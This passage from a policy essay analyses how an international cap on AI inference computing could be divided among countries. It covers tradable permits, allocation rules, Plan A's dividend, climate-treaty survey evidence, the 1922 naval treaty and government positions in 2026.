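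With trade, A buys permits from B until one more is worth the same in both countries. At that point the price is $5,000, A runs 300,000 chips and B runs 100,000. B has sold 200,000 permits for $1 billion a year, which costs A $10 per resident and brings B $3.33 per resident. A is $1 billion a year better off than it would be without trade, and B is $750 million better off.

If the treaty had instead allocated permits by existing capacity, giving A 360,000 and B 40,000, the price would still settle at $5,000 and A would still run 300,000 chips. But B would have to buy 60,000 permits for $300 million. The choice of rule is worth $1.3 billion a year to B and makes no difference to where the chips run.

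### What trade would pay each country

One unit in the common table is 200,000 permits, worth $1 billion a year at $5,000 each. The next table shows what the country or group in each row would earn or pay if trade restored today's distribution of chips. Under grandfathering, with the cap at today's total, nobody would pay anything.

| | Shares by population ($ billion a year) | Shares by market GDP ($ billion a year) | Existing capacity with the floor ($ billion a year) |
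|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −67.8 | −46 | −5.3 |
| China | +7 | +7 | −0.7 |
| European Union | +1.5 | +14 | −0.3 |
| India | +17 | +2.5 | +3.5 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | −1.4 | −0.4 | −0.15 |
| Brazil | +2.1 | +1.4 | +0.15 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | +14.9 | +1.7 | +3.65 |
| Rest of the world | +26.6 | +19.6 | −0.8 |

With permit trading, the population rule would cost American companies about $68 billion a year instead of cutting American capacity by 94 percent. That is 0.2 percent of American GDP and slightly more than the United States spent on foreign aid in 2024. The companies would pass part of the cost on to their customers, including those in poor countries. Sub-Saharan Africa would receive about $12 per person.

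The $5,000 permit price is an assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, or $8,000 a year if the chip lasts five years, so the permit would add more than half to the chip's yearly cost. The permit price could be much higher if the cap is tight and demand for AI far exceeds it. At $50,000, the United States would pay $678 billion a year for permits, more than 2 percent of its output, and sub-Saharan Africa would receive permit income equal to about 7 percent of its output.

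### Large buyers and reluctant sellers

Under a population rule, the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing would buy most of the permits sold. Suppose A's companies in the example bought through a single agent. Each extra permit it bought would raise the price of all the others, so the agent would stop at 133,000 permits and pay about $1,670 for each. B's income from permits would fall from $1 billion to $222 million. If B's government controlled all sales instead, it would also sell 133,000 permits, but at about $8,330 each, for $1.1 billion. Either way, A would run 233,000 chips instead of 300,000.

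Hahn showed in 1984 that a trader that can move the price doesn't distort the market if it starts with exactly the permits it will use. In the example, that means giving A 300,000 permits, which would leave B with nothing to sell.

Governments may also refuse to sell permits at any likely price. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes governments worldwide building their own AI capabilities out of concern about American and Chinese dominance, some for security reasons. Such a government could want to keep permits in reserve for its army or its future industry. India could afford to leave 17 spare units idle, which would cost it $17 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of its output.

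China would have even less reason to sell to its main rival. If China and India both kept their spare permits, about a third of the permits for sale under the population rule would be off the market, and the United States could run roughly 48 units instead of 72. The initial split would then matter a great deal for where chips run. There is some reason to expect countries to hold back permits, since Russia sold little of its large surplus under the Kyoto Protocol.

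A company that pays $40,000 for a chip wants permits for the chip's whole life, but a new government in the selling country might cancel the contract. If the buyer sees a one-in-five chance of cancellation each year after the first, it can expect only about 3.4 years of permits from a five-year contract. It could also lose money on a chip it can no longer use for serving. Poor countries with unstable governments would therefore get the lowest prices for their permits, even though the treaty gave them the same permits as everyone else.

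### Leases, price floors and limits on sales

A treaty registry could reduce the risk of cancellation by moving all five years' permits to the buyer when the contract starts. The seller could not take them back, and the treaty could keep them valid even if the seller withdrew from it. Each permit should still expire at the end of its year. Bornstein and Bedi's proposed scheme for companies lets firms store unused allowances, but a government that stored its 2027 permits and used them in 2030 would push the 2030 total above the cap.

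Leases would also let a country recover its share gradually. The Democratic Republic of the Congo could lease out a fifth of its 1.3 units each year on five-year contracts. At $5,000 a permit, it would earn $1.3 billion a year, about 1.5 percent of its GDP. From the sixth year, a fifth of its units would return each year, to be used at home or leased again. Without a limit on the length of contracts, a government short of money could sell 30 years of permits before an election and leave its successors with none.

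Sellers might also promise the same permits twice, or sell them and keep their own chips running. To prevent overselling, Kyoto required each country to keep a reserve in its registry equal to 90 percent of its allowance or to its recent emissions, whichever was lower. An inference treaty could likewise require each country to hold enough permits for the chips it is running. The Congo could still lease out nearly all of its permits because it runs few chips.

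A price floor can protect sellers from a dominant buyer. If the minimum price in the example were $5,000, A's agent could no longer push the price down by buying less. It would buy 200,000 permits, as in a competitive market, and B would get its full $1 billion. But a floor of $8,000 would cut sales to 140,000 permits and leave A with too few chips running. Negotiators would have to guess the competitive price before any permits had been traded.

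### Using AI without a data center

People can use AI even if their country has no chips or permits of its own. *The Compute North vs. the Compute South*, a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI models. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which cites these counts, China and the United States host 49 of the GPU-equipped regions and all other countries host 52. People in countries without GPU-equipped regions, which the 2024 study calls the "Compute Desert", rely mostly on machines abroad.

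The distance between a model and its users matters for some uses. GZERO Media (2026) reports that inference sites need to be much closer to users than training sites do, because even small delays matter. A signal from Nairobi to Virginia and back takes at least 0.12 seconds through optical fiber. That delay would disrupt a spoken conversation more than a written answer that takes ten seconds to produce, so a clinic could probably use a distant model for text.

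A cap would make the service more expensive everywhere. At the speed assumed for the minimum of 10,000 tokens per person per day, an H100 produces about 16 billion tokens a year. A $5,000 permit adds about $1.20 a year to the cost of each person's minimum, on top of $1.90 for the hardware. Under the population rule, a person in sub-Saharan Africa would receive $12 from permit sales if the government passed the money on, enough to pay for both about four times over. Under grandfathering, the same person would face the higher price and receive nothing.

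A foreign provider can withdraw even a paid service, and its government can force it to. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points to export controls, sanctions and the concentration of platforms as evidence that outsiders can restrict access to computing. A country can partly protect itself with an older model of its own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programs for the newest 2026 models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but finds that a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023 can be copied for single-digit millions in 2026. It concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model. The state would still need chips and permits to run that model, so permits have some value even to a country that buys all its AI abroad.

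### Why cheap electricity rarely attracts data centers

A country with spare permits and cheap power might hope to host data centers and sell inference abroad. Lokshin built the first formal trade model of such exports and fitted it to 85 countries. In the model, the cost of computing depends on hardware, electricity and the data center itself, and each country has limited capacity. Services sold across a border are effectively more expensive because network delay reduces their value and buyers add a "sovereignty premium" when they distrust the country where the machines are. Lokshin also corrected for energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are.

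Hardware makes up about 90 percent of the cost, and production costs vary by only 12 to 20 percent, so a buyer who adds a 14 percent premium for distrust cancels a 12 percent cost advantage. In the model, distrust among buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, eliminates nearly all the export potential of several low-cost developing countries. Financing can also put local operators at a disadvantage. If one pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a large cloud company from a rich country, its costs rise by about $0.29 per chip-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers.

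Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centers and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil receive the most investment among developing countries, although their costs rank in the middle. Lokshin concludes that countries need enforceable data rules, reliable power contracts, access to finance and good relations with their buyers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's emphasis on how fast countries can build also suggests that low costs are not enough.

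An inference cap would weaken the advantage of cheap power further. If hardware costs $8,000 a year per chip and makes up 90 percent of the total, a chip costs about $8,900 a year to run. A tradable permit would add the same amount in every country. At $5,000 per chip per year, it would raise the total to $13,900, and the 12 to 20 percent cost spread would shrink to about 8 to 13 percent. Receiving permits for free would not help Kyrgyzstan attract operators, because it could sell the same permits to a data center in Virginia.

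A ban on permit trade would change this if the treaty counted chips by location. American companies would have far more chips than permits, and could ship the surplus to countries with unused permits and serve their American customers from there. Scarcity raised A's value for one more permit to $15,000, far more than the financing penalty of $0.29 an hour, or about $2,500 a year. The host country would gain data centers and could charge for its permits through taxes or land prices. Serving from abroad would undo much of the ban's effect unless the American government blocked the chip exports.

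### Plan A's auction and its dividend

Plan A is an imagined deal between the United States and China to slow AI down. Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* summarizes how governments would spend the money from their permit auctions on a dividend for citizens. Participating countries limit growth in their production of computing and robots to fourfold a year, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong commentary that quotes the plan. In 2032 the American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 250 times the world's stock in May 2026, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

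An auction determines which companies get permits, but each country needs a cap before its government can sell any. According to the LessWrong commentary, setting these caps would probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, with no obvious figure on which the parties would agree. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's creators, explain that each country would regulate its own companies. If each government also collected its own companies' permit fees, countries with more existing capacity would receive more of the money, as they do under grandfathering.

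American adults would get most of the American revenue, starting at $45,000 each in 2032 and reaching $1 million by 2035, according to the plan as quoted in Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* The American government would also pay about 4 billion adults elsewhere an average of $1,200 each a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. Adults in China would get nothing from Washington because, under the plan's forecast, China would have a similar boom. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, puts the payments to Americans at $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

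With about 270 million American adults, Benzinga's figures imply that people abroad would receive about 28 percent of the money at first and 13 percent by 2035. An equal split of the initial payments among the same adults would give each about $4,000. These sums depend on AI taking over most work within a decade, and an inference cap on today's economy would raise far less. The AI Futures Project presents the effects of adopting the plan as predictions, so it intends the dividend figures to be taken seriously.

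Other countries would have little power to insist on their payments. In Astral Codex Ten's account, they follow the rules as something close to non-voting observers, and in exchange get data centers on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The post calls including them "a nice gesture", on the grounds that no other country could do much with AI anyway. A later American government could end this arrangement more easily than it could cancel permits that other countries held under a treaty.

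### Sharing the money or sharing the capacity

If the permit market worked perfectly, sharing revenue would leave each country with the same net gain or loss as sharing capacity. Suppose a treaty body auctioned all 100 units at $5,000 a permit and divided the $100 billion equally among the world's people. American companies would pay $72 billion and Americans would receive $4.2 billion, a net loss of $67.8 billion. Sub-Saharan Africa would pay $0.1 billion and receive $15 billion. Free trade in permits shared out by population would produce the same net amounts.

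Revenue sharing would avoid many of the practical problems. The Congo would not have to find buyers, India could not idle chips in Virginia by withholding its permits, and incumbents would keep running their data centers from the start. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing AI's benefits to raise living standards and sharing them to promote technological self-determination. Money serves the first purpose well, but for the second a country needs some capacity under its own control.

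Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare plans for sharing AI wealth within a country by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces it. Charity gives them none, and a cash income gives them only a vote for the politicians who tax the companies. Shares in the companies also give them votes as shareholders. A "kill switch" gives them the most control, because they could shut down equipment they own, much as workers can strike. A dividend from Washington to Nigeria is close to charity, since Nigerians cannot vote in American elections. A permit is closer to the kill switch, because if Nigeria leased out its permit and then declined to renew the lease, a chip in Virginia would have to stop serving.

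Trammell and Ho also note that people with cash can buy whatever they value most, including shares. A country with a guaranteed dividend could likewise spend the money on its own data centers. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs nearly $40 billion. At Colossus's rate of power use, running sub-Saharan Africa's 15 units would take about 4.5 gigawatts. Building that capacity would cost about $180 billion, or 12 years of the region's income from permits at $5,000 each. The region could build sooner only if it borrowed or permit prices rose.

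What remains in the country after that would depend on who owns the data centers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes a model in which foreigners own a fraction of machines and AI services, and the returns on that fraction go abroad. If foreigners owned 90 percent of a country's data centers, its residents would keep a tenth of the returns plus whatever their government could collect in tax. A country could therefore host its full share of the cap and still earn less from it than from leasing its permits.

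Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, argues for a global dividend system to share AI wealth, but a dividend lasts only as long as somebody keeps paying for it. An international body that sold the permits itself would be in a stronger position than one that relied on contributions, because a company that stopped paying would lose its right to serve users. Governments have let an international body collect money from a permit market before, on a very small scale. Kyoto's Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries cope with climate change, received 2 percent of the credits from emission-cutting projects in developing countries and raised roughly $200 million by selling them in its first decade. Auctioning the whole inference cap at $5,000 a permit would raise 500 times that amount every year.

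## Which rule could states agree to?

Permit trading changes who pays for a cap, but each government still has to decide whether to sign. The natural test is whether it expects to do better with the treaty than without it. It gives up computing capacity, and in return the risk of an AI catastrophe falls because other countries give up capacity too. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without the treaty, q the chance with it, and L the fraction of national output the country loses by running fewer chips. If a catastrophe would cost the country everything, signing pays when

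(1 − q) × (1 − L) > 1 − p

or, rearranged, when p − q > L × (1 − q). Suppose a country would lose 10 percent of its output and would still face a 5 percent risk under the treaty. It should sign only if the treaty lowers the risk by more than 9.5 percentage points.

### Capacity under each rule, now and in 2031

A country's loss depends on the capacity it would have had without a cap, which for most countries is far more than they have today. Europe 2031 projects that growth in the world's AI capacity will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, but its total of 370 gigawatts would still run about 1,230 units at Colossus's rate of power use. The 2031 column below uses the scenario's regional shares and, for India, the Gulf and Brazil, the giant projects it lists. The floor is a quarter of an equal share per person, and the mixed rule weights capacity and population equally.

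| | Now (units) | 2031, no cap (units) | Existing capacity | Population | Market GDP | PPP GDP | Capacity with floor | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 850 | 72 | 4.2 | 26 | 15 | 66.7 | 38.1 |
| China | 10 | 185 | 10 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| European Union | 4 | 56 | 4 | 5.5 | 18 | 14 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| India | 1 | 17 | 1 | 18 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | 2 | 28 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.85 | 1.3 |
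| Brazil | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | none listed | 0.1 | 15 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 3.75 | 7.6 |
| Rest of the world | 10.4 | 89 | 10.4 | 37 | 30 | 35 | 9.6 | 23.7 |

The United States and the Gulf states would have less capacity than they do today under every rule except grandfathering. China would lose capacity only under the floor, and only 0.7 units. If negotiators set the cap below 100 units, the United States and China would also lose capacity under grandfathering. India, Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa would not lose capacity under any rule.

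The cuts are much larger when measured against the capacity projected for 2031. Under the most favorable rule, the United States would have 8 percent of its projected capacity and China 11 percent. Only India, under the population rule, would match its projected capacity, and sub-Saharan Africa would gain under any rule that gives it more than it has now. The figure for China, 185 units, is probably too high because it is based on electric power. It would fall to about 80 if Chinese chips stay as far behind in efficiency as they are now.

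### How much safety would have to be worth

If α is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more inference, the treaty would reduce output by a fraction L = 1 − (capacity with the treaty ÷ capacity without it)^α. The table gives this loss in 2031 for two values of α. If the treaty removed the risk entirely, each figure would also be the smallest risk, in percent, that would justify signing.

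| Rule (100-unit cap) | United States, α = 0.05 | China, α = 0.05 | United States, α = 0.3 | China, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing capacity | 12 | 14 | 52 | 58 |
| Capacity with floor | 12 | 14 | 53 | 59 |
| Mixed | 14 | 12 | 61 | 54 |
| Market GDP | 16 | 11 | 65 | 51 |
| PPP GDP | 18 | 11 | 70 | 49 |
| Population | 23 | 11 | 80 | 51 |

The choice of rule affects the United States much more than China. But even the best rule would reduce US output by 12 percent at the lower value of α, so most of the American loss comes from the size of the cap. A cap of 400 units divided in proportion to market GDP would give the United States 104 units and reduce its output by 10 percent, a smaller loss than under a freeze at today's total. A looser cap can therefore offset the US loss from a more equal split, though it would presumably reduce the risk by less.

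These numbers are rough, since nobody knows whether α would stay constant while a country's capacity fell 200-fold. Permit trading would also narrow the gap between the rules.

The weakest part of the agreement may be its safety benefit. A cap on inference alone leaves training unlimited, so companies could move idle serving chips into research that makes models more capable. That could even raise the risk, in which case no government should give up anything for the cap. A treaty that required large cuts in serving would also need to limit capabilities research.

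### Negotiators and citizens tend to prefer the cheap rule

Climate talks provide the best evidence on how people choose between sharing rules. In *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009) calculated what four rules would cost each major party in 2020. In 2004 they had also asked roughly 1,500 people involved in climate policy how strongly each party supported each rule, and 230 answered.

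Respondents thought the European Union and Russia favored the rules that would cost them less. Some 78 percent thought the EU strongly favored making polluters pay, its cheapest option, and 40 percent thought it favored equal emissions per person, its most expensive. The pattern held only partly for the United States and the developing countries' group, which includes China. Respondents mostly thought the United States supported equal percentage cuts, which amount to grandfathering. Only 30 percent thought it supported sharing costs by ability to pay, which the model had found would be cheapest for it. Equal shares per person suited the developing countries' group best, but respondents thought the group supported two costlier rules just as strongly.

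Respondents described how parties behaved rather than what they themselves wanted, so the study measures reputation. They also explained their own region's position more kindly than those of other regions. A government that proposes the population rule for inference should expect its rivals to attribute the proposal to self-interest, whatever its reasons.

Ordinary citizens lean the same way. *A Fair Share* (Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 909 Americans and 1,264 residents of four Chinese cities in late 2009. It asked them to assume that the world would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60 percent, and to choose repeatedly between pairs of options that each combined a sharing rule with a monthly cost to their household.

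Americans preferred to divide the cost of cutting emissions according to current emissions. Under that rule, their group, the richest high-emitting countries, would pay 42 percent of the total, compared with 67 percent under a rule based on historical emissions. Chinese respondents preferred the historical rule, under which China's group would pay 18 percent, and least liked the current-emissions rule, under which it would pay 40 percent. They held their preferences more strongly than the Americans did. Self-interest doesn't fully explain these preferences, because Americans least liked an equal right to emit, which would have cost their group less than the historical rule. The Chinese sample was urban and unusually well educated, so we can infer little from it about rural China.

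A decade later, Resources for the Future's *Climate Consensus across Continents* reported that Americans, Chinese and Swedes had become more alike in how much they would pay to cut emissions. People who agree on the size of the effort may still disagree about how to share it.

### Why public support for equal shares has not produced a treaty

The largest survey is more favorable to the population rule. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) analyzed answers from 40,680 people in 20 countries, collected in 2021 and 2022. In high-income countries, 64 percent supported a global carbon budget divided into tradable national shares. Dividing it in proportion to population was the most popular method and had majority support in every country, while grandfathering was the least popular everywhere. The population question was worded differently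 in the United States, France and Denmark, so the American result is not strictly comparable.

Fabre and colleagues then surveyed 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries in 2023. They described a scheme that would auction emission rights and give every adult in the world an equal payment, and they explained that a typical Westerner would lose money. Even so, 54 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Europeans supported it. The researchers also used a method that lets respondents hide their individual answers, and found no sign that people were exaggerating their support.

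They suggest five reasons why governments have not acted on this support:

- Politicians may not know that it exists.
- Citizens and officials may assume that other countries, especially the United States, would refuse.
- Media and elections frame politics nationally.
- Many people have never heard of a specific proposal, or think such schemes are technically unworkable.
- The wealthiest people, who would pay, have great influence over public debate.

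These hypotheses still need testing, and some of the survey's numbers suggest a simpler explanation, that support is broad but not very intense. When Americans divided 100 points among six randomly chosen policies, the scheme got 15.4, slightly below the average of 16.7. Reading a list of arguments for and against it lowered American support by 11 points. A president who proposed it would gain few votes and face well-funded opponents with a great deal to lose.

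Opposition to equal shares of inference would be even more concentrated, since five companies own most of the world's AI computing. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and Congress would have to pass laws binding the companies. No one has surveyed people on how to divide AI capacity, and voters who accept a higher gasoline price might react differently to sharing a technology that their government describes as vital to national security.

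### The naval ratio of 1922

Rival powers once agreed to limit their most important weapons in fixed proportions. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building battleships, scrap many of those they had, and keep roughly their existing relative strength. The treaty they signed the following February allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American, British and Japanese limits form the 5:5:3 ratio for which the treaty is remembered.

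The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used grandfathering, and it started the same arguments as a chip baseline would. Hughes counted unfinished ships as well as those in service, which favored the United States. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American total and got 60. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew it would accept 60. Japan also won a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including at American bases on Guam and in the Philippines, and it kept a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap.

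Both concessions make sense under the participation test. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy and could not have won a building race against the United States. Britain had the world's largest navy but accepted equality with the Americans because it expected to fall behind if the race continued.

Because the treaty limited battleships, the navies competed by building cruisers, which it restricted in size but not in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the ratios to smaller ships. Many Japanese naval officers considered it a humiliation, and a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi that November. Japan then asked for the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. When they refused, it gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Resentment of the ratio was only one cause,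 since Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and its aims in Asia had grown. But the treaty had no way to revise the ratio as Japan's power grew, so Japan could either remain at 60 percent or leave.

China's starting position is far weaker than Japan's was. Its 10 units are 14 percent of the American total, and its economy is large enough for it to expect to narrow the gap. A ratio based on present strength would be harder for China to accept than 5:3 was for Japan.

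### Would China accept parity, or the United States allow it?

The same dispute arises over Plan A, an imagined deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's creators think China could agree because it also fears losing control of AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. Critics reply that China might accept equality but would never sign a treaty that made it permanently inferior, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. If the critics are right, no version of the deal would satisfy both countries.

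Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes the fullest case for this view. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections would show whether a country is keeping its promises, but would not make those promises worth keeping. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders may understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. The plan's creators each put the chance of it happening at between 3 and 15 percent, and estimate a 48 percent chance that such an agreement would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years.

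Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* also argues that neither the United States nor China will sign anything that locks in the other's advantage. The American company Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that the United States and its allies can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, and argues that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. A US government that follows this advice will not offer China parity.

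The leading country might accept equality if it thought its lead was ending, as Britain did in the naval treaty. American officials have no reason to think that today, since forecasts put the United States at about 70 percent of world capacity into the 2030s. They might reconsider if Chinese models caught up anyway, or if an accident made the race look more dangerous than losing the lead.

Negotiators could also define parity in more than one way. Equal units per person would give China four times the American share. Equal units per dollar of output would give the United States about 1.5 times China's share, close to the 5:3 naval ratio. A third option is an equal legal ceiling, which Japan asked for in 1934. If both countries could run up to 72 units, the United States would not have to switch off any chips, and China could say it had signed as an equal. China would still need years to build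 or buy the 62 units it lacks. The American lead would still depend on export controls and on how good Chinese chips become, rather than on the treaty.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government has said how it would divide an inference cap, so their likely positions have to come from what they say and do about related matters.

President Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails on AI as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Both statements are compatible with a narrow safety agreement, but hardly with a formula that takes chips from American companies.

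China has linked AI safety to its access to chips. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", according to a column in Jewish World Review. Beijing has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and supports two United Nations initiatives. Its demands suggest that it might accept limits in return for access to chips, since a share of the cap would be worth little to China if it lacked the chips to use it.

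In November 2026 the European Union's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030, according to EUbusiness, though this is not an agreed target. That figure falls between the EU's share of world GDP at purchasing power parity (14 percent) and at market exchange rates (18 percent), so the EU would probably favor a rule based on economic output. Europe 2031 describes a similar path to 15 percent by 2031. It estimates that about nine percentage points of the gain would come from the American share and 1.5 from China's, because chipmakers are already producing nearly all they can.

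India has the most to gain from dividing the cap by population. In 2007 it applied the same principle to itself, when Prime Minister Manmohan Singh promised that its greenhouse gas emissions per person would never exceed those of developed countries. India has a second reason to favor this rule, since a tight cap divided any other way would leave it without enough capacity to run the data centers it has announced. The Gulf states would lose from a population rule and from any tight cap. The Emirates, which left OPEC after a quota dispute, would probably resist an inference quota too, unless the treaty counted inference run in their data centers against the quotas of the countries where the users live.

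Groups of developing countries have asked for AI access and skills more than for shares of a global cap. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the United Nations on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In July 2025, BRICS leaders called for the United Nations to lead AI governance and for fairer access to AI. Neither text proposed a quota, but these governments could easily ask for quotas if a cap made inference capacity scarce.

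Britain is trying to bring these countries together. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact would not limit capacity. But the G20 is a sensible place to begin, since its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the European Union and the African Union.

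### Whose consent is indispensable

The United States and China hold about 82 of the 100 units, and either could defeat a cap alone. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and China can make its own.

The next group is the places that make chips or the equipment to produce them. Taiwan manufactures nearly all the best AI chips, South Korea makes much of their memory, Japan supplies materials and tools, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Astral Codex Ten treats these places as dependents that will do what Washington or Beijing tells them, while Friedman expects them to bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees. Experience supports parts of both views. American pressure has led the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, but it took long negotiations. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*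 (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) concludes that Europe's strategic levers give it only limited influence, which suggests that the EU could delay a deal but not dictate the formula.

The participation test works differently for countries other than the United States and China. If those two sign, a small country benefits from the lower risk whether it signs or not, and its own chips barely affect that risk. It would do better outside the treaty, where it could build freely. Outside it, India could run the 17 units its developers have announced, instead of the one it would get under grandfathering.

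Signatories could change that calculation by refusing to sell chips to countries that stay out. If India stayed out, its capacity would shrink as its chips wore out, toward what it could make or smuggle. Joining might then be better for India even if its share were only one unit. This pressure might get countries to sign, but it would repeat the mistake of the American chip ceilings, and a government that signed under threat would probably leave when it found another supplier.

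The treaty would have to bind host countries such as Malaysia and the Emirates, because American companies could otherwise ship their surplus chips there. Hidden chips are a smaller problem. Plan A estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than India has now but too few to undo a worldwide cap.

### Packages that remain possible

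Any rule that takes most of the American capacity fails at once, unless permits are tradable and cheap. That rules out population or output as the only basis for a cap at today's total. The table compares three packages that avoid such a cut:

- A freeze keeps every country at its present capacity.
- Shared growth keeps present capacity and adds another 100 units, divided half by population and half by PPP GDP.
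- Equal ceilings let the United States and China each run up to 72 units, while other countries keep their present capacity or the floor, whichever is higher.

| | Freeze | Shared growth | Equal ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cap (units) | 100 | 200 | 169 |
| United States | 72 | 81.6 | 72 |
| China | 10 | 28.5 | 72 |
| European Union | 4 | 13.8 | 4 |
| India | 1 | 14.3 | 4.5 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | 2 | 3.2 | 2 |
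| Brazil | 0.5 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | 9.3 | 3.75 |
| Rest of the world | 10.4 | 46.4 | 10.4 |
| American loss of output in 2031, α = 0.05 (%) | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Chinese loss of output in 2031, α = 0.05 (%) | 14 | 9 | 5 |

Freezing each country's inference at its current level is the easiest rule to calculate but the least likely to hold. It would set China's limit at a seventh of the US limit, and India would have no reason to join except the threat of losing its chip supply.

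Equal ceilings would reduce US output no more than a freeze would, and China's output much less, assuming China could fill its ceiling. But American politicians would have to vote for a treaty that entitled China to seven times its present capacity. They would probably demand to keep US export controls, and China would probably demand their removal. A "chips for safety" exchange, in which Washington eases controls as inspections begin, might satisfy both sides. If China got neither the chips nor the right to buy them, it would have an equal ceiling that it could not fill.

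Shared growth spreads the gains most widely. No country gives up a working chip, and the American lead over China narrows from about 7 to 1 to about 3 to 1. There is some evidence that negotiators can accept such a mixture of rules. Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2021), in *Negotiating weights for burden sharing rules in international climate negotiations*, asked climate delegates to divide 100 percentage points among as many as eight sharing rules. The 329 usable answers came from 112 countries, and delegates from every major group were willing to give some weight to rules other than their favorite. Their views were closest on ability to pay and furthest apart on charging countries for current emissions. Giving up points in a survey has no consequences for a delegate, however, and the sample included nobody from India.

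The main drawback of shared growth is that it doubles the cap, which makes it less safe. At the recent rate of growth, the world would fill the extra 100 units in about seven months if chips went wherever companies wanted them. Filling them would take longer if they were reserved for particular countries, because most of those countries lack the power stations and money. A treaty could release the new units in steps, and only after inspectors had confirmed that the earlier limits were working.

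Friedman recommends starting with much less than any of these: narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and notice periods for leaving. For an inference cap, that could mean a shared register of large data centers, with each country reporting how much capacity it uses to serve customers. The register would supply the missing figures that every formula needs. To keep countries from racing to build before the baseline is set, governments could agree beforehand that capacity added after the register opens won't affect any country's share.
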